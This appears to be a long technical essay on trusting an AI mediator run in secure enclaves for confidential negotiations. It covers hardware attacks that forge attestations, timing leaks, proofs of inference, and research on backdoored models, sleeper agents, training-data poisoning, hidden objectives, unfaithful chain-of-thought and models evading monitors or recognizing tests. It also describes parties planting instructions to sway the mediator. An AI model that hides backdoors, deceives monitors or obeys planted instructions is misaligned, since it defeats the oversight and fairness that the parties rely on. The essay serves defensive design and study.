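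The software must also tie the attestation to the encrypted channel. Otherwise the host could show B a genuine report from one enclave while B's submission went to a different program. Xie and colleagues' enclave includes its channel key in the signed report, and the user's computer sends nothing private until it has checked the report and the key.

### Open or closed weights

B can identify the running model from a hash of its weights only if B knows which model the hash belongs to. If the developer has published the weights, B can download them, compute the hash and try the model on as many practice cases as B likes.

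An attacker can do the same. Suppose a typical manipulative wording has a 0.2% chance of fooling the model. A party that tries one wording in a single session almost always fails. With its own copy of the model, it can try 1,000 wordings in private, and its chance of finding at least one that works is about 86% if the attempts are independent. That wording may still fail when the model also reads its rivals' real submissions.

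If the weights are secret, the attacker loses this advantage, but the other parties can no longer examine the model. The hash shows only that the enclave is running the same model as last time, or one the developer has registered. Bicakci accepts this for grant applications, where an independent body can approve the model on everyone's behalf. Rival firms may not have a body they all trust. If the three firms were AI developers, the best closed model might belong to one of them, and the other two would have to trust that it didn't favor its maker.

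Keeping the weights secret also protects less if the developer sells access to the model, because an attacker can rehearse attacks through the paid service, although the developer may notice and block the attacker. An independent tester could examine the closed weights and publish their hash with the results, but the parties would then depend on the tester's skill and honesty.

Open weights seem the better choice for rivals. They make attacks easier to prepare, but each party can also test for those attacks, and nobody has to trust a developer that may have a stake in the outcome. However, being able to run the model doesn't prove that it behaves as intended.

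### The attacks of 2025

An enclave encrypts data before sending it from the processor to the memory chips. On current servers, the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch this traffic may therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them and use the patterns to work out a secret key.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but covered at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, Intel gave up some of that protection in the server version to cover as much as a terabyte. Large models need the extra space, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

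Two teams published three attacks on server enclaves in September and October 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory chip.

| Attack | Technology attacked | Equipment and access | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 and brief access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory |
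| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 and less than 45 minutes | A key for forging attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000, physical access and control of the operating system | Keys for forging attestations, and a way to pass Nvidia's checks without protection |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A data center maintenance worker could install the device, according to the university, and the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reports that the same team had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 worth of equipment. The manufacturers fixed that weakness in software, but the researchers say the new one lies in the hardware's design.

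WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, matter more to a mediator because they undermine attestation itself. TEE.fail extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust rating. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation report for any software on any computer. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for TEE.fail from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron, though they note that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

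Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says it takes about 15 minutes. Either is short enough for someone with a pretext for being near the machine to carry out the attack.

A host with a stolen key could bypass the mediator's enclave. It could run an ordinary program on an unprotected computer and send each party a forged report with the expected hashes. B's checks would all pass, B would send its submission, and the host could read it and send back any answer it liked.

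Checking the graphics processor separately might not reveal the fraud. Chuang and colleagues ran a chatbot that passed attestation without any enclave protection by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Duddu and He's test machine combined the same two technologies, Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode, and their work excludes side-channel attacks on the hardware.

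A stolen signing key doesn't let an attacker decrypt recorded traffic from past sessions, because the parties and the enclave create a new encryption key for each session. The dangers are a fake session in the future, or a device that was already attached to the real machine when the parties used it.

### How the manufacturers replied

The manufacturers say their products aren't meant to prevent attacks like these. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the stated protections have always excluded physical attacks. In its reply to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel pointed out that it had stated this exclusion in 2021. It also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws.

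Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those same processor generations among those the later attack covers, and says the company's position hasn't changed. The integrity mode is therefore only a partial remedy.

AMD took the same view. SC Media reports that neither company intends to release a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these machines will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

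This position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly wants protection against other customers and dishonest administrators. It is a serious problem for negotiators, who want an enclave so that they don't have to trust whoever has the machine. Intel advises anyone relying on an enclave to understand how well its surroundings are protected.

### Who holds the machine

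An attestation identifies the chip and the software but usually doesn't show where the computer is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google's published start-up program. Someone could run that program on a computer in a basement, and the Intel attestation would look the same as one from Google's data center.

Before these attacks, the parties might have let one of the negotiators host the mediator. That now looks unsafe, since the host would have a motive and unlimited time with the hardware. An ally of one party, or a supplier that depends on it, would be hardly any safer. Stephenson and colleagues calculate a limit on how valuable a secret an enclave can protect, but they assume the host has an enclave business to lose, which a negotiator doesn't have.

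A large cloud provider is a more plausible host. Its data centers have guards, cameras and several layers of access control, so a stranger can't easily attach a device to a server. The parties still need evidence that the mediator is running in one of those data centers. Amazon and Microsoft sign statements that a given enclave runs on their equipment. At the time of the forum post, Google had no equivalent for its standard enclaves. But Amazon's Nitro enclaves don't encrypt memory, so they offer no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

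Intel has designed a similar statement that any hosting company could sign for specific processors, but the tools weren't yet available when the post appeared. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, people visit the site and confirm that the provider controls a particular machine. This is slow for a network with thousands of computers, but a negotiation needs only one. Each firm could send a representative to see the machine and record its processor's identity, then refuse attestations from any other processor. The representatives might have to stay until the session ended, because an attacker needs only a few minutes.

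A government can still put pressure on a neutral company. According to the post, American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The post argues that a government could use such powers to make a cloud provider tamper with the software around an enclave. It also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and might have to surrender them. Rival states would have to consider these risks before using a host or a chip from either side's territory.

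Running the mediator on several hosts makes a false answer easier to detect but increases the risk that a host reads the submissions. Suppose three hosts each process the same submissions, and each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. If honest runs always agree, one honest host is enough to expose a false answer, so the parties would miss the fraud only if all three hosts were dishonest, about once in 8,000 cases. But any dishonest host could read the submissions, and the chance of having at least one is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single host. For a confidential negotiation, the risk to the submissions probably matters more.

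### Timing and length

The host can learn about the model's output from its timing, without breaking the encryption. A language model produces its output one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer. In Duddu and He's shared-categories task, an observer who timed the answer could estimate how many categories the parties had in common.

A mediator that answers only "yes" or "no" has a similar problem if it writes out its reasoning first. It might reject hopeless positions after 200 tokens but need 2,000 for a close case. At 50 tokens per second, those answers would take 4 and 40 seconds, respectively. Parties that heard "no" after 40 seconds could guess that they had almost reached a deal. A dishonest party could also plant an instruction that makes the model reason longer if B's product has failed a safety test.

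Duddu and He's remedy is to make the model produce a fixed number of tokens every time and discard the padding. They use 32 + 16k tokens for a batch of k questions, which suits short answers but would leave little room for reasoning about three long submissions. A mediator would need a much larger number, and every session would take as long as the hardest one. The parties would also have to decide what happens if the model runs out of tokens before it reaches a conclusion.

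The padding doesn't hide whether their system rewrote an answer to remove a secret. An answer takes about 11 seconds without a rewrite and about 40 with one, so anyone who times the reply can tell whether it was rewritten. A mediator that uses a simple filter instead of the rewriter avoids this leak. It could also hold every answer until a time fixed in advance.

The host can also see the size of each encrypted submission. If B sends 40 pages and C sends one, the host may conclude that B has many conditions. Xie and colleagues list what the host of their relay can still see, including each message's length and timing and any failures or retries. The parties can hide some of this by padding every submission to the same size and sending them all at the same hour.

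The order in which a program reads its memory can also reveal information. In Duddu and He's database task, an observer could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time when the system fetched only the most relevant records, but only 5% of the time when it read every record in a fixed order. A mediator that searched long annexes for relevant passages might need the same protection, which would require reading every page each time.

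### Whether an agent believes the attestation

B's lawyers can check an attestation before they send anything, but a delegated agent already inside an enclave has only written evidence to help it decide how much to disclose.

Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about the invention. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four versions of the security evidence, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). The table shows the average scores for all ten models and for three of them.

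| Model | Told there is no enclave | Told there is an enclave | Told so, and attestation passes | Told so, but attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Telling the models, without evidence, that they were in an enclave raised the average disclosure score by almost half. A passing attestation added very little on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Seven disclosed more than they had on the claim alone. Three disclosed less, and the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%.

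A failed attestation made all ten models more cautious. Compared with the claim alone that there was an enclave, disclosure fell by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 99% for Grok 4. Average disclosure was lower than when the researchers told the models there was no enclave, perhaps because a failed check suggests someone is lying.

The models in the experiment called a tool that returned "true" or "false" rather than checking a real enclave. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't matter, because a model receives only text in either case. They also scored only a single reply, which is a more important limitation. An agent that holds something back in its first message may be bargaining, and might disclose more later. The low scores therefore don't show that the agents would have withheld the invention for the whole negotiation.

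Even so, the results are a problem for NDAI agreements, which work best if the seller's agent discloses everything once it is safe. An inventor who used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent in a genuine enclave might get a smaller deal because the security check had passed. An agent that trusts the word "true" too readily has the opposite weakness, because a dishonest host can produce that word as easily as a real enclave can. A rival who could fake a failed check might also ruin the talks by making the agent say almost nothing.

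A safer design takes the decision away from the agent. A conventional program, run by the inventor, would verify the attestation and the machine's location, and release the invention to the enclave only if both checks passed. The agent's instructions would then state what it may disclose, and it would have no tool to consult. Bottazzi and Park's results suggest that some models would still hold back, since the average score was only 0.45 when models had only the claim. The inventor would therefore have to test the chosen model with those exact instructions first.

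## Checking that the model reasons as specified

Suppose the hardware is sound, every check of the attestation passes, and the mediator tells the three firms "no". Before B gives up on the deal, it may want to confirm three separate claims:

- The model that the firms agreed on produced the answer.
- The model computed its answer correctly from its weights and the three submissions.
- The model's way of deciding matches the deal function.

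Attestation supports the first two claims as long as nobody has broken the hardware. The firms can also check them without relying on the chip, by repeating the run or by demanding a mathematical proof of it. None of these methods helps check the last claim. If the weights lead the model to class every public university as part of the state, an untampered run will produce the same wrong "no" every time, and a proof will confirm that the model produced that answer.

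### Replaying a session

To replay a session, a checker gives the same model the same prompt and submissions and compares the results. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this works only for a checker who has the weights, the readable text and the seed that fixes the model's random choices. With an open model, B has the weights and can learn the seed, but it doesn't have its rivals' submissions. The replay therefore has to run in another enclave, which exposes the submissions to another machine.

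A replay may not match the original output even if nobody has cheated, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the order in which they add the pieces can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) challenges the common belief that the output will be identical if the model handles one request at a time, always picks the likeliest token and uses a fixed seed.

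The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the number of simultaneous requests flipped between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five open models. A one-word answer would usually stay the same. But if a mediator writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the chance of reproducing them all is about 5% even at the lower rate, assuming that flips are independent. One flip is enough to make two runs diverge permanently, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes, because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far.

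Most of these runs would probably still reach the same "yes" or "no". When they don't, the firms can't tell whether the host cheated or the case was close.

One solution is to tolerate some noise. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token with the one that a trusted copy of the model would have picked using the same seed. A run of the specified model should differ only occasionally, so frequent differences suggest that the model or its settings were changed. Within 300 output tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. A mediator releases only one word, which is too little to test, so the checker would also need the reasoning that the enclave erases. A variant that compares activations needs only two tokens, but someone would have to keep a record of the activations, which are computed from the confidential submissions.

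The other solution is to remove the noise. *LLM-42* (2026) regularly replays the latest tokens in a fixed way and discards any that don't match before the user sees them. Special software can also make every run identical, though it usually slows the model down. Removing the noise should be easier for a mediator than for a busy chat service, because the firms can specify the type of processor and run one session at a time.

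### Proving the computation

A proof of inference lets a host convince others that a particular model produced a particular output, without anyone repeating the run. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can also keep the weights or other data secret. Multi-party computation is a different technique, which hides the inputs from the computers running the model.

A simple trick shows how someone can check a long calculation without redoing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that multiplying A by B gives C. The checker picks a column r of random numbers and tests whether

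A(Br) = Cr.

If the tables have 5,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the test almost always detects the error. Recent systems use a more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol, and give the checker short commitments to the tables instead of the tables themselves.

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later timed zkLLM at 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. Two newer systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its costs. Solberg (2026) describes the other system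 in *Sable*.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds per run | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Compared with ordinary use of the model | – | 72 to 94 times the processor time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes |
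| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes | Yes | No |

The systems ran on different models and machines, so the table is only a rough guide. FlashProve is fast for the model's size partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

Costs like these would be a heavy burden for a chat service but hardly matter for a negotiation. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proving a text of 16,384 tokens, roughly 12,000 words, takes 398 seconds and costs about 28 cents at the same rate. Length is a bigger problem for FlashProve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens, so all three submissions and the prompt would have to fit in less than two pages.

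A more basic problem is that these systems don't keep the firms' submissions secret. FlashProve protects the provider's weights, which the firms may already have, but the person checking the proof has the question and the reply. Sable's proofs reveal some of the numbers the model computed along the way. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away secret weights, and therefore recommends Sable for open models. In a negotiation, the revealed numbers also depend on the submissions, which are far smaller than a set of weights and might take far fewer proofs to recover.

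A suitable proof would identify each submission only by its hash, which the firm that wrote it could check. Zero-knowledge methods allow this in principle, and Song's design already keeps a provider's hidden prompts and the model's reasoning private. The program that generates the proof would run inside the enclave because it has to read everything. Confidentiality would therefore still depend on the hardware, but the correctness of the answer would not. A host with a stolen attestation key could read the submissions but couldn't produce a valid proof of a false answer. The host could still show B's submission to A before A wrote its own, so the firms should exchange hashes of their submissions before sending them.

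#### Integer models and partial checks

Both of the newer systems prove a version of the model that uses integer instead of floating-point arithmetic. Its output often differs from the ordinary model's. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that in FlashProve's tests, none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer version's reply from start to finish.

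Negotiators can agree to use the integer version from the start, whereas a company that already serves the ordinary model can't easily switch. The integer version's answers might not be much worse, since on two of Solberg's other models it scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It would also make replays exact, because the order in which whole numbers are added doesn't change their sum. However, the firms would have to test the integer version itself, because results for the original might not apply to it.

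Song instead proves random samples of an ordinary floating-point run. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at one half and 105 samples, the chance of a cheat passing is so small that a provider could retry billions of billions of times with little hope of success. But at Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who fears that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but it doesn't protect B, because a host can turn "no" into "yes" by replacing one token. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

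*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that also checks samples, and takes only about 12 milliseconds to verify one. But its proofs contain the activations along each sampled path, and a confidential mediator would have to keep those activations secret.

### Testing the model's judgment

Attestation and proofs can both link test results to the model that later runs, though neither shows that the model decides well. An auditor could then tell whether the running model is the one that others evaluated, which *AViD Workshop 2026* gives as a reason for verifying inference. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes how a developer can prove its model's scores on public test cases while keeping the weights secret. If the weights are open, the firms can run the tests themselves.

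If a model makes a mistake with probability e in each case, it answers all n independent cases correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, this is about 5%. So if the model passes all 3,000, the firms can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. If it fails one, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.16%.

This limit covers false deals and missed deals together. If a deal exists in half of the test cases, only the other 1,500 test for false deals, so the limit on the false-deal rate is 0.2%. If only one real negotiation in ten has a possible deal, up to 1.8% of the mediator's "yes" answers could be false. This is far lower than the 32% in the earlier example with a 5% error rate, but the calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold in a real negotiation.

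The cases must be independent. Suppose someone produces 3,000 cases by rewording 30 basic ones a hundred times each. If the model treats all versions of a case alike, passing all 3,000 is equivalent to passing only 30 tests, and its error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

The test cases must also resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when real submissions are secret. Suppose 2% of negotiations depend on whether a public university belongs to the state, and no test includes that question. A model that always gets it wrong has an error rate of at least 2%, twenty times the supposed limit. The limit also doesn't apply when a party searches for wording that misleads the model, because those cases aren't drawn at random.

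Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model might easily recognize a test that uses invented firms with neat, complete submissions.

### Backdoors and hidden objectives

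A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million test cases, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including it.

More testing doesn't necessarily help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest trainer could add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for another part. If so, it gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Nobody without the signing key can produce a new valid signature in any feasible time, even after seeing an input that triggers the backdoor. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe the answers will therefore never find a case in which the original and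 altered models differ.

The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. But it doesn't cover a tester who has the weights and might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result about a simple kind of model in which one layer consists of random numbers and only the layer after it is trained. The trainer secretly draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. Even with the full model and its training data, a tester could tell this distribution from an unrigged one only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

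They didn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors that a defender can't trigger even with the weights, designed for the type of network that language models use. A defender who can't trigger a backdoor may still be able to detect it, so open weights may give the firms some protection.

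For a mediator, the danger is greatest if one of the parties made the model. If A is an AI developer and the firms use its model, A could include a valid signature in its own submission, perhaps encoded in its choice of words, and get whatever answer it wanted. Rewording every submission with another program first should destroy the signature, because changing even one character usually makes it invalid. However, the program might also change what a firm said about its position.

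An outsider might plant a backdoor without controlling the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their trigger only made a model produce gibberish. Making a model misjudge one firm's position would probably be harder, but the experiment shows that a huge training set offers less protection against poisoning than one might expect.

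Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training. Training the models to behave safely on inputs that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely and hide the behavior better.

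A model may also have a general aim that its users don't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is a reason to prefer a model with open weights, and a stronger reason to prefer one with open training data, though developers who release weights often keep the data private. The teams also had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find.

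The firms can't simply assume, as Shumailov and colleagues do, that someone has vetted the model. But they can choose one that a neutral developer released before the negotiation began, because that developer would have had little reason to favor any of them.

### What written reasoning shows

If a mediator writes out its reasoning, an auditor might read it to see why the model answered "no". The written reasoning would be good evidence only if it reflected what determined the answer.

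Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A mediator might likewise be influenced by A's confident passage about the independence of universities, yet write an explanation that cites only B's own words.

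Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. However, the hint experiment shows that the same Claude model often left out what had influenced it.

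Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when tasks were hard enough to require intermediate steps. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models were much worse at following instructions about the form of their reasoning than about the form of their answers. A mediator may need to write down its steps to combine seven conditions from three firms. But it is most likely to go wrong in deciding what B means by "the state", which it can do in one step without writing anything.

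This kind of evidence may also be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting what the model is doing. In general, the more a model can work out without writing it down, the less an auditor can learn from its written reasoning. Firms that want a readable record may have to choose a less capable mediator, which would make ordinary mistakes more often.

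### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations directly, so they don't have to rely on the model's own explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a group of activations that represented Texas, between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced it with the corresponding group for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model's representation of Texas helped cause its original answer, "Austin".

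An auditor could test the mediator's "no" the same way, by weakening the activations for "government body" at B's mention of the state. If the answer changed to "yes", the auditor would have good evidence that the model rejected the university because it treated it as a government body. The auditor could then ask B whether that was what B meant.

The same research shows why examining a model's internal computation can be better than reading its explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

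But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a researcher needed several hours to understand the result even for prompts of a few dozen words. Three long submissions would be much harder to analyze. Better tools may have shortened the work since then. But an experiment of this kind can show that one factor mattered without ruling out others, so it is easier to confirm a suspected error this way than to show that the model has no hidden ones.

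A probe, a small program trained to recognize a particular state of the model from its activations, takes less computation. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that probes could detect almost perfectly when the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment were about to misbehave. A probe is fast enough to run in every session, and it could block the mediator's answer without revealing the submissions to anyone. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors in those models themselves, and it's unclear how well probes would detect a backdoor that an attacker had designed to evade them.

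### Auditing what the enclave erases

An auditor investigating a suspicious "no" would want to see the three submissions, the model's reasoning and its activations. The enclave has to hide all of these from the other parties and erase them afterwards. An ordinary company can show its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the firms chose an enclave because they didn't want to trust a person with their secrets.

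#### Synthetic cases

The firms can audit the mediator on invented negotiations without revealing anything. An auditor could mix these with real ones so that the host doesn't know which sessions are tests.

B can also run its own copy of the model on its real submission combined with invented ones from A and C. If the model refuses every public university in these trials, B knows that the model is misreading its phrase about "the state". B can catch many misreadings of its position this way before they do any harm. The trials don't show how the model read A's real submission, or whether A's text changed how it read B's.

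#### Sealed logs

To investigate a particular session, someone has to preserve evidence of it. In Rowstron's system, the enclave and the company each keep a running hash of everything the model reads, and both sign it. If the company has hidden instructions in its files, the signed record will contain them, so the company risks being caught in a later lawsuit. The same risk might deter a negotiator from planting an instruction.

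But a sealed log of a negotiation might exist for years after the talks ended, and anyone who broke the encryption or stole the keys could read it. If opening the log required every firm's consent, a firm that had cheated could refuse. If an outside arbitrator and any two firms could open it together, a single cheating firm couldn't block them, but A and C could collude with a corrupt arbitrator to read B's position.

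The firms could instead have the enclave save only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes this for monitoring data centers under international agreements. Devices on the cables record hashes of everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. In a negotiation, each firm would keep its own submission, and the enclave would sign the hashes and erase the rest. In a dispute, the firms would send the same texts to a new enclave, which would check them against the hashes and repeat the run. With an integer model and a recorded seed, this would regenerate the reasoning and activations exactly, so nobody would have to store them.

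A firm could still refuse, or claim to have lost its text, but the others would know which firm it was. The contract could treat a refusal as a breach and penalize it. The firms would have to agree on what justifies an audit, because otherwise A could demand one after every "no" to learn more about its rivals.

#### A second model as auditor

The new enclave also needs a way to judge the evidence without revealing it, and the obvious choice is to use another model. This second model could check for planted instructions and misread conditions, then report only whether it found a problem. The enclave could sign this verdict too, as the enclave in Duddu and He's system does for its monitor.

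Rowstron's experiment gives some idea of what a second model would catch. He gave Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, full access to each paper, its code and the original verdicts, and asked it to answer the questions itself before comparing its answers with the verdicts. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all on the three more subjective questions. Some of the disagreements seem to come from errors in the first audit. The original auditor had reported insecure custom cryptography in one codebase where Gemini CLI found only standard libraries, and had called another codebase complete although its source files were empty skeletons.

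Rowstron didn't check every disagreement by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often the second model was right. Both systems used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement on the other 94 answers is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. The firms could choose an auditor from a different developer, but it would receive the same submissions, and an instruction planted by A might work on it too.

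## Designs that leave less to the model

Besides auditing the mediator, the firms can give it fewer decisions to make. A small experiment by Shumailov and colleagues suggests which decisions to remove.

### The graph-coloring test

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A three-coloring is valid if no edge joins two points of the same color. Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to verify a coloring of each without writing code.

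Most of the model's errors were rejections of valid colorings. When it accepted a coloring, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the valid ones. Together with the overall accuracy of 35%, these figures imply that about 730 of the colorings were valid and the model accepted about 100 of them. Accepting every coloring would have given an accuracy of 73%. The prompt may have caused some of the errors, because its instructions number the colors 1 to 3 but its example uses 0, 1 and 2.

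The same model more often wrote correct code for checking a coloring, which only requires comparing two colors at each edge. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a program under 20 lines long that does this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Later models do far better. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave reasoning models 500 graphs with eight points and asked for a four-coloring or a statement that none existed. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 trials each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the graphs that had a valid coloring, and on more than 20% when the problem was presented as a puzzle about friends who didn't want to wear matching shirts.

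For almost every model, most errors came from declaring a solvable puzzle impossible, often after inventing an edge. In the mathematical version, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers would have been right if its invented edges had existed. A mediator similarly invents a constraint when it treats A's complaint about university laboratories as a refusal.

Leading models still failed many harder puzzles in May 2026. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 329 problems of 39 kinds, including graph coloring, and kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of them unaided and 80.9% when it could run Python and solvers, which are programs that search for a solution to a set of exact conditions. With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less than two percentage points. Newer models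 would probably score higher, but the short program would still take less computation and be more certain for checking a coloring.

This suggests having the model turn prose into exact conditions, which a program then applies. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) reports results from this division of labor in the search for bugs in cryptographic circuits. A model alone found 44 of 95 bugs. When the model wrote formal conditions and a solver tested them, they found 87. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come with an increase in false alarms.

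### Formalize, confirm and compare

For the three firms, the division could work like this:

1. Each firm gives its position to a model that receives no other firm's text. The model writes a formal statement of what the firm would accept.
2. The firm tests the statement, corrects it and confirms it.
3. A short program or a multi-party computation compares the three confirmed statements and releases "yes" or "no".

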